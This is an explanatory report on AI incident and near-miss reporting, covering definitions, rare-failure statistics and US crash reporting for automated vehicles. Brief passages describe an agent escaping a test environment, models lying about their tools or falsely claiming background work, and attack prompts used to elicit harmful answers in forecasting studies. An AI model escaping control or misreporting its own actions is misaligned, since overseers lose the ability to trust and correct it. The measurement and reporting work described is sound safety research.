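# Incident and near-miss reporting as shared data for AI safety

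## What incident and near-miss reports record, and what they are used for

An incident report is a written record of an event in which a system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. A near-miss report records an event that could have led to either but did not. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have long collected both so that people who were not there can learn from what happened. With AI systems, the practice is newer and much less consistent. Companies that run automated vehicles on American roads must report crashes to a federal regulator, volunteers and researchers keep public databases of AI failures, and some AI laboratories investigate their own incidents and publish the results. People hope to learn from these records how AI systems fail in rare cases, which testing before release does a poor job of showing.

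### One evening, told twice

In a hypothetical case, an automated car's camera software sometimes fails to recognise a pedestrian whose head and shoulders are behind an open umbrella. On a wet evening, a woman with an umbrella steps onto a crossing. The car does not slow down, hits her and breaks her leg.

If the woman had heard the tyres on the wet road and jumped back onto the kerb, the same car, running the same software at the same speed, would have driven on without hitting her. She would have walked home unhurt, and quite possibly nobody would have written anything down.

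The weakness in the software is the hazard, a condition that existed for weeks before either evening. The collision is an incident and the jump back to the kerb is a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. It adds a stage between the hazard and these outcomes called a situation, in which the hazard meets surroundings where it matters, here rain, an umbrella and a crossing. The two endings differ because of the woman's hearing, which has nothing to do with the car. Both evenings therefore hold almost the same information about the software, which is the main argument for recording near misses.

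"Accident" is a looser word that mostly concerns intent. In an early coding of 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, the coders marked 72 as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. The collision at the crossing is both an incident and an accident, but many incidents are not accidents. For example, one entry on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page in September 2026 concerns a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reading system to track a woman he was seeing.

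### Where the definitions disagree

People who collect these records disagree about what belongs in them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts both harm and "near harm" as incidents. For an event to count as near harm, the system must have helped to start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something independent of the system must have broken the chain. The case of the woman who jumped out of the car's way meets this test because her jump was independent of the system. If the car's own emergency brake had stopped it a metre short, the event would usually not count, because the brake is a built-in safeguard. The guide classifies a hazard with no event attached to it separately, as an "issue".

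The OECD, an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards for mostly rich countries, counts an event as an incident only if it leads to actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, lists the harms that qualify: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is a "hazard". Wei and Heim instead use that word for a condition of the system. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD applies its definitions to a daily feed of world news.

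American agencies took a third approach in October 2026 with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance covers agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them act over many steps, and uses "super intelligence" where most people write AI. It defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed, even if no outsider is harmed. A control near-miss occurs when there is a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but none happens.

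Suppose an agent escapes from a sealed test environment onto the open internet, does nothing there and stops. Under the American guidance, this is very likely a control incident. Under the OECD's definitions, it is at most a hazard. Editors of the AI Incident Database would probably file it as an issue, since no outside factor intervened. The broken leg is an incident for both the OECD and the database, but it fits the American definition poorly because a camera that misses a pedestrian has not obviously escaped anyone's control. Statutes add their own thresholds, most of which are narrower.

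The emergency-brake case seems to me the telling one for anybody who wants data.

An archive of public harm can reasonably leave out an event in which a backup system stepped in. A developer would very much want a record of it, because a backup that repeatedly has to step in is evidence that the main system is failing.

Whether a collection includes near misses also affects how many events there are to count. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If AI systems fail in similar proportions, a collection without near misses omits most of the evidence.

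A database that accepts near misses may still collect few of them. In the early coding of the AI Incident Database, 41 entries involved harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Among the entries the coders could classify, harm outnumbered near misses, the reverse of the hospital pattern. This is probably because the database depends on public documents, and journalists seldom write about accidents that were narrowly avoided. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of AI near misses.

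### How reports arrive, and who reads them

In a mandatory system, a law or order requires someone, usually a company, to report. It normally covers only severe harm. Such a system does not depend on goodwill. One analysis that Wei and Heim cite attributes 90% of the reports in the US drug and device regulator's central database to manufacturers with a legal duty to report. But the system is less effective when the duty is worded unclearly. When the US road safety agency was unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problem the agency had identified.

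Voluntary systems can collect reports that the law does not require, especially of near misses, but people need a reason to use them. American aviation's confidential reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975, while a railway scheme modelled on it attracted 23 of about 800 companies.

Either arrangement can be confidential, meaning that the recipient knows who sent the report but does not disclose the name. In an anonymous system, even the recipient does not know who sent it. This protects the reporter better but makes it hard for an investigator to ask follow-up questions.

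What a report achieves depends largely on who receives it. A regulator can order a repair or impose a fine, but the prospect of a fine discourages candid reporting. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and punishment, because the two goals call for opposite designs. A neutral third party with no power to punish tends to receive more information, but it cannot compel anyone to act. Rivals could make the best use of the technical detail because they build similar systems, but companies are least willing to share it with them. The public can read only what someone is willing to publish. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly, but leave all three to the developer's discretion.

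These recipients are usually not the first to learn of a problem. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, and 10% told a government agency. Wei and Heim expect the same pattern in AI, where the company running the service has the most direct contact with users. Even that company does not detect every incident itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

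### Four uses, and what each one needs

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem what purposes incident reports should serve, and therefore what the reports should contain. People mostly hope that the reports will serve four purposes.

| Use | Question it answers | What the record must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Is something new going wrong? | System and version, date, rough outcome |
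| Learning causes | Why did it happen? | Version, context, full logs, outcome, recent changes to the system or its oversight |
| Estimating failure rates | How often does it happen? | Version, outcome, every event above a fixed threshold, and exposure |
| Cases for training and evaluation | Can developers reproduce the failure and check that it is gone? | Version, exact inputs and context, full logs, outcome, and the correct behaviour |

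Early warning is the use that needs the least detail. A report that version 4.2 of a self-driving system hit a pedestrian carrying an umbrella is enough to make another developer check how its own system handles umbrellas, provided that the report arrives soon. Even here the version matters, because without it nobody can tell whether cars with the fault are still on the road.

Finding the cause of an incident takes far more information. An investigator needs the camera recordings, a record of how the software interpreted them, and any recent changes to settings. For an AI agent, the investigator needs a log of the instructions it received, the actions it took and the permissions it held. Existing templates differ in how much of this they require. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form records the product and its software version but leaves the definitive root cause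 to a final report, while the OECD's framework collects causal categories from the start. Full logs can also contain users' private data, and removing names does not reliably protect it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work.

Calculating a failure rate requires a measure of exposure, the amount of use during which the failure could have occurred. Ten umbrella collisions are alarming after a hundred thousand miles and much less so after a billion. Nothing happens on almost all of those miles, so someone has to count them separately from the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list the timeline, system, cause and impact as elements common to reporting templates, but not exposure. Rates also become less reliable when companies don't report all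 the events that meet a reporting rule, whereas an early warning can still be useful despite such underreporting.

### Why training and testing miss rare failures

The fourth use depends on how developers make and check a model. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. In later rounds, developers often have the model attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that score well. In an evaluation, they leave the values unchanged and score the model on a set of test cases. A failure that rarely appears in the training examples has little influence on training, and it may not appear in the evaluation either. If a model fails badly on one task in 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks has about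 a 90% chance of showing no such failure. Once users give the same model ten million tasks a day, it will fail this way about a hundred times a day.

That arithmetic is optimistic because it assumes that the test resembles real use. Sidhu and colleagues point out that tests cover the failures someone anticipated, but systems in real use also face deliberate attacks and uses nobody planned for. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that even perfectly designed safety policies will not stop every serious harm, so governments need reports of what goes wrong after release.

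An incident record could in principle bring the missing cases back to the developers, but only if it is the right kind of record. Every carmaker might learn of the umbrella collision from a news story within a day, but the story could still contain nothing that an engineer could replay. The car's own recording could become a test case by the end of the week, but only for the company that holds it. Neither source gives the number of miles driven. The kinds of record therefore differ in which of the four uses they can serve.

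## How many rare failures a shared record must hold: the statistics

Developers can use the same arithmetic that shows how easily a test misses a rare failure to calculate how much failure-free use they need before calling a failure rare. For serious failures, this is often more than one company can collect and check, which is the statistical case for sharing records.

### The 3/p bound

If each task is an independent trial that fails with probability p, the probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A developer who has seen n clean trials wants to rule out a failure rate of p or higher. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means that a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time if the rate were p. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3, so n is about 3/p.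 Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to automated cars. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during that driving would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

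Harder questions need far more driving, and milder events far less:

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than this, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

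In the second row, an analyst needs about (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, events to estimate a rate to within 20%, however long they take to accumulate. The third row assumes the analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not prove autonomous cars safe before release. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list thread, one contributor objects to their assumption of a 100-car fleet. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The objection is fair, but those cars would already be on sale. The human benchmark would probably also have changed by then, as it did between 1994 and 2013, when the American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles.

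In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that must succeed 99.999% of the time. Bounding its failure rate at one in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs without a failure, and measuring the rate takes more. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) puts the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a one-in-100,000 event at around a million, which would contain about ten failures.

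### One company's tasks and five companies' tasks

An agent might make a destructive mistake, such as deleting a customer's database, once in a million tasks. Showing that the rate is no higher than that would take three million tasks without such a mistake. But the agent does sometimes fail, so the developer is more likely to be estimating the rate from a few failures.

If failures occur at a rate of one per million tasks, a company that checks a million tasks a month expects one failure a month and has a 37% chance of seeing none. If it sees exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.03 to 5.6 per million, which is almost useless. If five such companies pool a month of data, they expect five failures, and the chance of seeing none drops to 0.7%. Five failures in five million tasks give an interval of 0.3 to 2.3 per million. Collecting the 96 failures needed to estimate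 the rate to within 20% would take one company eight years and the five together about 19 months.

A task counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT replies. If their audit had caught every failure, the 3/p bound would have excluded any kind more common than 0.4 per 100,000 replies. They assumed instead that the audit would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. These assumptions raised the threshold nearly sevenfold, to about 2.9 per 100,000.

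### Why the number of reports is not a failure rate

A shared record holds reports, and their number depends on more than how often systems fail:

expected reports = exposure × failure rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting

Imagine two companies that each run ten million agent tasks. Company A's agent fails once per million tasks, which makes ten failures. A detects eight and reports all eight. Company B's agent fails four times as often, which makes 40 failures, but B detects only ten and reports three. B therefore looks safer in a ranking by number of reports. Dividing reports by tasks does not change the ranking, because both companies ran the same number of tasks. A fair comparison also requires each company's chances of detecting a failure and of reporting one it has detected, and B may not know its own chance of detection.

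Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If A installs a better monitor next year, its reports will go up even though its agent has not changed.

Underreporting can also distort the human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, but an estimate that allows for unreported crashes is 382. A robotaxi fleet that had 250 crashes over that distance and reported every one would look about a third worse than human drivers on the first figure and about a third better on the second. Published robotaxi comparisons have to account for this difference in reporting. Raw counts in AI incident databases don't even include a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, from which to calculate a rate.

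### Heinrich's ratio

Serious failures are scarce, and estimating their number from near misses requires a known ratio between the two. The estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and proposed in 1931 that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. If that ratio were fixed, a company with 3,000 accidents without injury on file could expect about ten major injuries.

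Heinrich's ratio is not fixed. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for Indian intensive care units, notes that people call it a law although it was only an estimate. Heinrich's original files are lost, so nobody can check it. Frank Bird later analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and found one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. The labels also vary. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* gives a version of Bird's pyramid in which the 600 are unsafe acts and the 30 are near misses. A 1991 study of work in confined spaces found 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death, presumably because mistakes in places such as a gas-filled tank seldom cause only minor injuries.

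The more practical criticism is that managers who believe in the ratio focus on whatever is common. A 2010 study of the oil and gas industry found that minor accidents had fallen significantly while deaths had stopped falling for five to eight years. It attributed the lack of progress on deaths to the focus on minor accidents.

It is still true, more narrowly, that minor and serious accidents of the same kind often share causes. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* interprets Heinrich this way, and *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites statistical work on workplace accidents that supports the theory. On this reading, a near miss in which a pedestrian with an umbrella jumps clear is good evidence about collisions with people carrying umbrellas, but a thousand harsh stops at traffic lights are not. A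 company could halve the number of those stops without making people with umbrellas any safer.

### Extreme value theory

A fixed ratio treats all near misses alike. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood, also accounts for how close each one came to being an accident.

The analyst first needs a measure that shrinks continuously to zero at the accident, such as the number of seconds by which a car and a pedestrian missed each other. The analyst then keeps only the closest encounters, because those with ten seconds to spare provide little information about collisions. The theory's central result is that the extreme end of a wide range of distributions takes one of a few standard shapes. In the simplest, each equal step towards the accident makes events rarer by the same factor, so a plot of the logarithm of their frequency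 is a straight line. The analyst fits the line to the close calls and extends it to the point where the measure is zero.

Suppose a fleet records 100,000 encounters with pedestrians and no collisions. The gap was under 1.5 seconds in 100 of them, under one second in ten, and under half a second in one. Each half-second reduction in the gap makes the event ten times rarer, so extrapolating to a gap of zero gives one collision per million encounters. The 3/p bound, which uses just the absence of collisions, could rule out only rates above about one in 33,000.

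Extrapolating from close calls to collisions assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that collisions happen in the same way as close calls. The umbrella fault breaks the second assumption. If the close calls all involve pedestrians whom the car detected but braked for a little late, they carry no information about a pedestrian whom it never detected.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

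Anthropic researchers applied the same theory to chatbots in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A single answer is either harmful or harmless, so they first needed to measure how close a question came to producing a harmful one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question may produce 9,999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. A question's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. A question with a probability of one in 10,000 is in effect a near miss, even if the model refused to answer it. The researchers converted each probability into a score, −log(−log p), because the highest scores then tend to follow the straight line that the theory predicts.

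The team had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then measured how likely several Claude models were to answer each question with a particular harmful sentence. The team fitted the line to the ten highest scores in samples of 100 to 1,000 questions and used it to forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other questions.

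The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 and underestimated 72% of the time, against 34% for the tail method. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled answers repeatedly and checked them for a keyword that marked useful instructions, instead of relying on one fixed sentence. The error in that experiment was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5.

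In all these experiments, the test questions and the later questions came from the same source. Two later papers are relevant to how much that matters.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model would need. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the copy, and weighted each answer by how likely the original was to give it. The method becomes unreliable if the copy seldom produces the harmful answers that the original would give, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage.

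Angell and colleagues also reworded the questions. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in a million tries, but it gave one to a paraphrase with the same meaning 19% of the time. An incident report that summarises a prompt may therefore describe a different risk from the one the user ran into. The team also used 30% of its 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecast was accurate. This was a mild test, because the second group came from the same source and was little more than twice as large.

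The results for prompts from real users are much less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the Anthropic method to user prompts labelled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They attribute the worst failures of this kind to rare types of input that appear in use but not in the test set. In one of their constructed experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one, and the line fitted to the ordinary prompts did not predict the attacks' effects.

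Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model to make its failures easier to forecast, and doing so cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. Shared reports can also help. If only one company has seen a rare type of input, a single good example of it may improve the other companies' forecasts more than another million ordinary conversations would.

### When pooling misleads

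The five companies above could pool their data because their agents failed at the same rate. Suppose instead that four of the agents fail once in ten million tasks and the fifth fails once in 200,000. If each company contributes a million tasks, the pooled rate is still about one failure per million. That rate is wrong for all five agents, and it doesn't show that one company accounts for more than 90% of the failures.

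Labelling every report and every unit of exposure with the system it came from solves this, but leaves only a small sample for each company. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each company's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further the less data the company has. It works only if the systems are somewhat alike, and analysts can seldom tell from the data whether that is true of two companies' agents.

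New versions cause the same problem within one company. A developer that checks a million tasks a month and replaces its agent every three months will have enough failure-free tasks to rule out a failure rate of one per million only on the day it retires that version. Carrying the count over to the next version assumes that the update changed nothing relevant. Williams and colleagues found that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rate at which OpenAI's model lied about its tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, while the rate of false claims to be working in the background fell by about half. Pooling equal numbers of replies from both versions would give a rate of 136 for lying about tools, about twice the older model's rate and two-thirds of the newer one's. Rates often changed even more while a single model was in service, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the model's standing instructions.

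Old reports and reports from elsewhere are still useful. A failure in last year's model is poor evidence of this year's failure rate, but it is still worth testing whether this year's model fails the same way.

### Estimating the events that nobody reported

Comparing two incomplete lists of the same events gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of the next catch is marked.

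Suppose a regulator's file holds 60 incidents, a database built from news stories holds 40, and 12 appear in both. The news database then holds 20% of the regulator's incidents. If it also holds 20% of all incidents, the total is 200. The two lists contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither. In general, the estimated total is the size of the first list times the size of the second, divided by the number of incidents on both.

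The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is unlikely to hold for AI incidents, because severe events attract both journalists and regulators, and a news story may prompt a company to report. Both effects inflate the overlap and make the estimate too low. As an extreme example, suppose there are 100 severe incidents and 900 minor ones, and each list independently catches half of the severe incidents and none of the minor ones. Each list then holds 50 incidents, with 25 on both, so the formula gives a total of 100 and misses all 900 minor incidents.

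Matching errors can instead inflate the estimated total. If the regulator's file omits the location and the news story has the wrong date, an analyst may count one crash as two, which shrinks the overlap between the lists. A third list lets analysts model some of the dependence between sources. All the lists must still use the same definition of an incident and record enough detail, such as the date, place and system version, for someone to recognise the same event in different lists.

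## Mandatory crash reports for automated vehicles

Companies that put automated vehicles on American roads must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA introduced this requirement in its 2021 Standing General Order, which it has since amended three times. The Order covers automated driving systems (ADS), which do all the driving under set conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. NHTSA collects the reports to find safety defects. Researchers also use them to compare robotaxis with human drivers, although NHTSA did not design them for that.

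### Which crashes a company must report

The Order applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it: carmakers, suppliers and developers of the systems, and operators of ADS fleets. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) gives their number as 108, and by May 2026 there were 106. The Order does not require drivers or private owners to report.

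The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle is involved if it contributes to the crash, even if it doesn't touch anything. For example, it is involved if it brakes for no reason and the car behind swerves into a lamp post.

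The system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch it on counts too. Without this window, companies could leave out every crash in which the system switched off a second before the impact.

For both kinds of system, a company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed away. Most other ADS crashes go into a monthly report.

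The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash, which may be long after the crash. A signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story counts as notice, even if the company has not checked the facts. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

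If an automated driving system (ADS) hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg, its operator has five days to report the crash. The operator doesn't have to report a near miss in which she jumps clear, because there was no impact.

### How the Order changed between 2021 and 2025

The table compares NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) with the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) and the current version. It omits the first amendment (August 2021), which added an online portal without changing the substance.

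| | June 2021 | April 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day, update on day 10 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | 1 day, if involved in any way | 1 day, if involved in any way | 5 days, only if a vehicle strikes the person |
| Air bag opens | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days for ADS, no report for Level 2 |
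| Other ADS crashes | Monthly, all of them | Monthly, all of them | Monthly, above a damage threshold |
| Several companies share responsibility | Each reports | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
| Month with nothing to report | Company must confirm this | Company must confirm this | No report |

The damage threshold for minor ADS crashes is $1,000. A company must still report a crash below the threshold if its vehicle hit another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle in the crash. The threshold therefore mainly removes cases in which another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi.

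Since June 2025, carmakers have had to report fewer Level 2 crashes involving vulnerable road users. Suppose a Level 2 car brakes sharply for a pedestrian and a van hits it from behind. Nobody goes to hospital and no air bag opens, but a truck has to tow the car away. Under the 2021 and 2023 versions, the carmaker had to report this crash within a day if anyone alleged that the pedestrian had contributed to it by influencing the driving. The carmaker no longer has to report it, although the operator of an ADS would still have to report such a crash.

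In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the programme, which advisers to the incoming Trump administration had reportedly wanted to end. But it objected to dropping the requirement to report Level 2 tow-away crashes, and argued that NHTSA had done nothing about companies that underreport, which it considered the more serious problem.

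### The published fields, and the three that companies can withhold

NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets and updates them monthly. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, each entry gives the company, the vehicle's make, model and year, the month of the crash, the type of road, what the vehicle collided with, whether police investigated, and a written narrative of events before, during and after the crash. To protect privacy, NHTSA removes the day of the month and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number. The spreadsheets hold no camera recordings or sensor logs, so an engineer who wants to simulate a crash has to reconstruct it from the description.

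Companies can claim that three fields contain confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. To make a claim, a company ticks a box beside the field, puts brackets around the parts of the narrative it considers confidential, and sends NHTSA a separate justification. NHTSA sees everything, but it withholds the marked text from the public until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

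These three fields are important because every use of incident records depends on the system's version, and the narrative contains most of what a reader can learn about causes. If a company withholds all three, the public learns only that a certain model of car hit a pedestrian in a certain month on a certain kind of road, which is not enough for a rival to check its own software.

Companies use this right differently. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, generally leaves its account of each crash readable. Tesla withholds contextual information in the vast majority of its driver-assistance crash reports, according to Basenor's *Tesla ADAS Crash Reports Hit Record Highs* (2026), a vendor's blog post that relies on the journalist Fred Lambert's work. Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) identified three more fatal crashes in the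 federal filings for which Tesla had reported that one of its systems was engaged, and questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, wants NHTSA to stop companies from redacting entire narratives. In a letter to the agency, IIHS (2026) also questioned why some entries omit road names, which other federal crash databases include. Without road names, entries are harder to match to police reports or news stories.

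### How many crashes there are, and what happens in them

An NHTSA analyst counted 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an ADS had been engaged within the 30-second window. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) reports that crashes of cars and other light vehicles rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, with another 434 in the first half of 2025. NHTSA now expects about 5,400 ADS crash reports and 3,700 Level 2 reports a year. If the ADS forecast is right, one year will have more than three times as many crashes as the first four years combined.

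Most of the ADS crashes provide little information about how automated driving fails. The vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the crashes with the ADS engaged. In 97% of the 446 rear-end crashes of light vehicles, another vehicle ran into the automated one. In another 191 crashes, a vehicle or object backed into the automated vehicle. Many of these reports probably describe ordinary human mistakes, although a stationary car can be partly to blame, for example if it stopped somewhere no driver would expect.

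The failures engineers would most like to study are rare. Only 21 of the 1,437 light-vehicle crashes were in the category for forward impacts with a pedestrian or animal, so four years of mandatory reports from every ADS company in the country may not include any collisions of a more specific kind, such as one with a person carrying an umbrella.

IIHS had the same problem when it used the reports to compare driverless vehicles with human drivers. It excluded 25% of the separate incidents because they did not happen on a public road, a human was driving, or no crash occurred. It judged 78% of the rest to be milder than the crashes people usually report to police. That left about one incident in six for the comparison.

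NHTSA warns users about three further problems, the first of which is duplication. Until June 2025, a car's manufacturer, its software developer and its fleet operator could all be required to report the same crash, and each could then file updates. NHTSA adds an identifier that links reports of the same crash, but it can be missing or wrong if a company entered the vehicle's details incorrectly.

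Companies also differ in how much they know about their vehicles' crashes. Robotaxis record their driving with many sensors, and their operators usually learn of a crash almost at once. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and many cannot send crash data to the manufacturer, which may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. A carmaker whose cars reliably send crash data can therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars crash just as often.

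Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. When NHTSA first released the crash data in 2022, it concluded that nobody could use them to compare manufacturers' safety.

Tesla's recent crash counts are hard to interpret without the missing mileage. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 950 crashes in the first nine months of 2026 that involved Tesla's driver-assistance systems and in which an air bag opened, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles. But Tesla's own safety reports show that the share of miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42%. City streets are harder to drive on, so the crash rate could have risen even if the software had not become any worse.

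### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo publishes the missing denominator, its driverless mileage, on its website. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025) divided the crashes Waymo had reported under the Order by that mileage through the end of January 2025. Waymo employees wrote the study, which *Traffic Injury Prevention* published after peer review.

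They compared the result with police-reported crashes of human drivers, matched by vehicle type, road type and area. Waymo's vehicles had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with a suspected serious injury or death, and in which an air bag opened. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with an injury were 96% less common than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those in which an air bag opened were 91% less common (76% to 98%). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types.

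Police never learn of some crashes involving human drivers, so the Waymo team divided the human injury rate by 0.68, federal researchers' estimate of the share of injury crashes reported to police. This correction raises the human rate by nearly half, which favours Waymo, but without it the 96% reduction at intersections would still be about 94%. The team made no such correction for air-bag crashes.

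The study is strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths, because it covered only about a fifth of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed. Outsiders can check the crashes against the federal file, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

Other researchers are starting to publish comparisons. In October, *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reported on a study in which the gap between robotaxis and human drivers was widest in Phoenix. If safety differs that much between cities, a national mileage figure is not enough, because a fleet's overall crash rate will change whenever the fleet expands to a city where driving is harder. IIHS has asked NHTSA to require every fleet to report its monthly mileage by location.

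### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA does not need mileage data for the Order's original purpose. A cluster of similar crashes is enough reason to demand more data from the company, and the agency says Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations.

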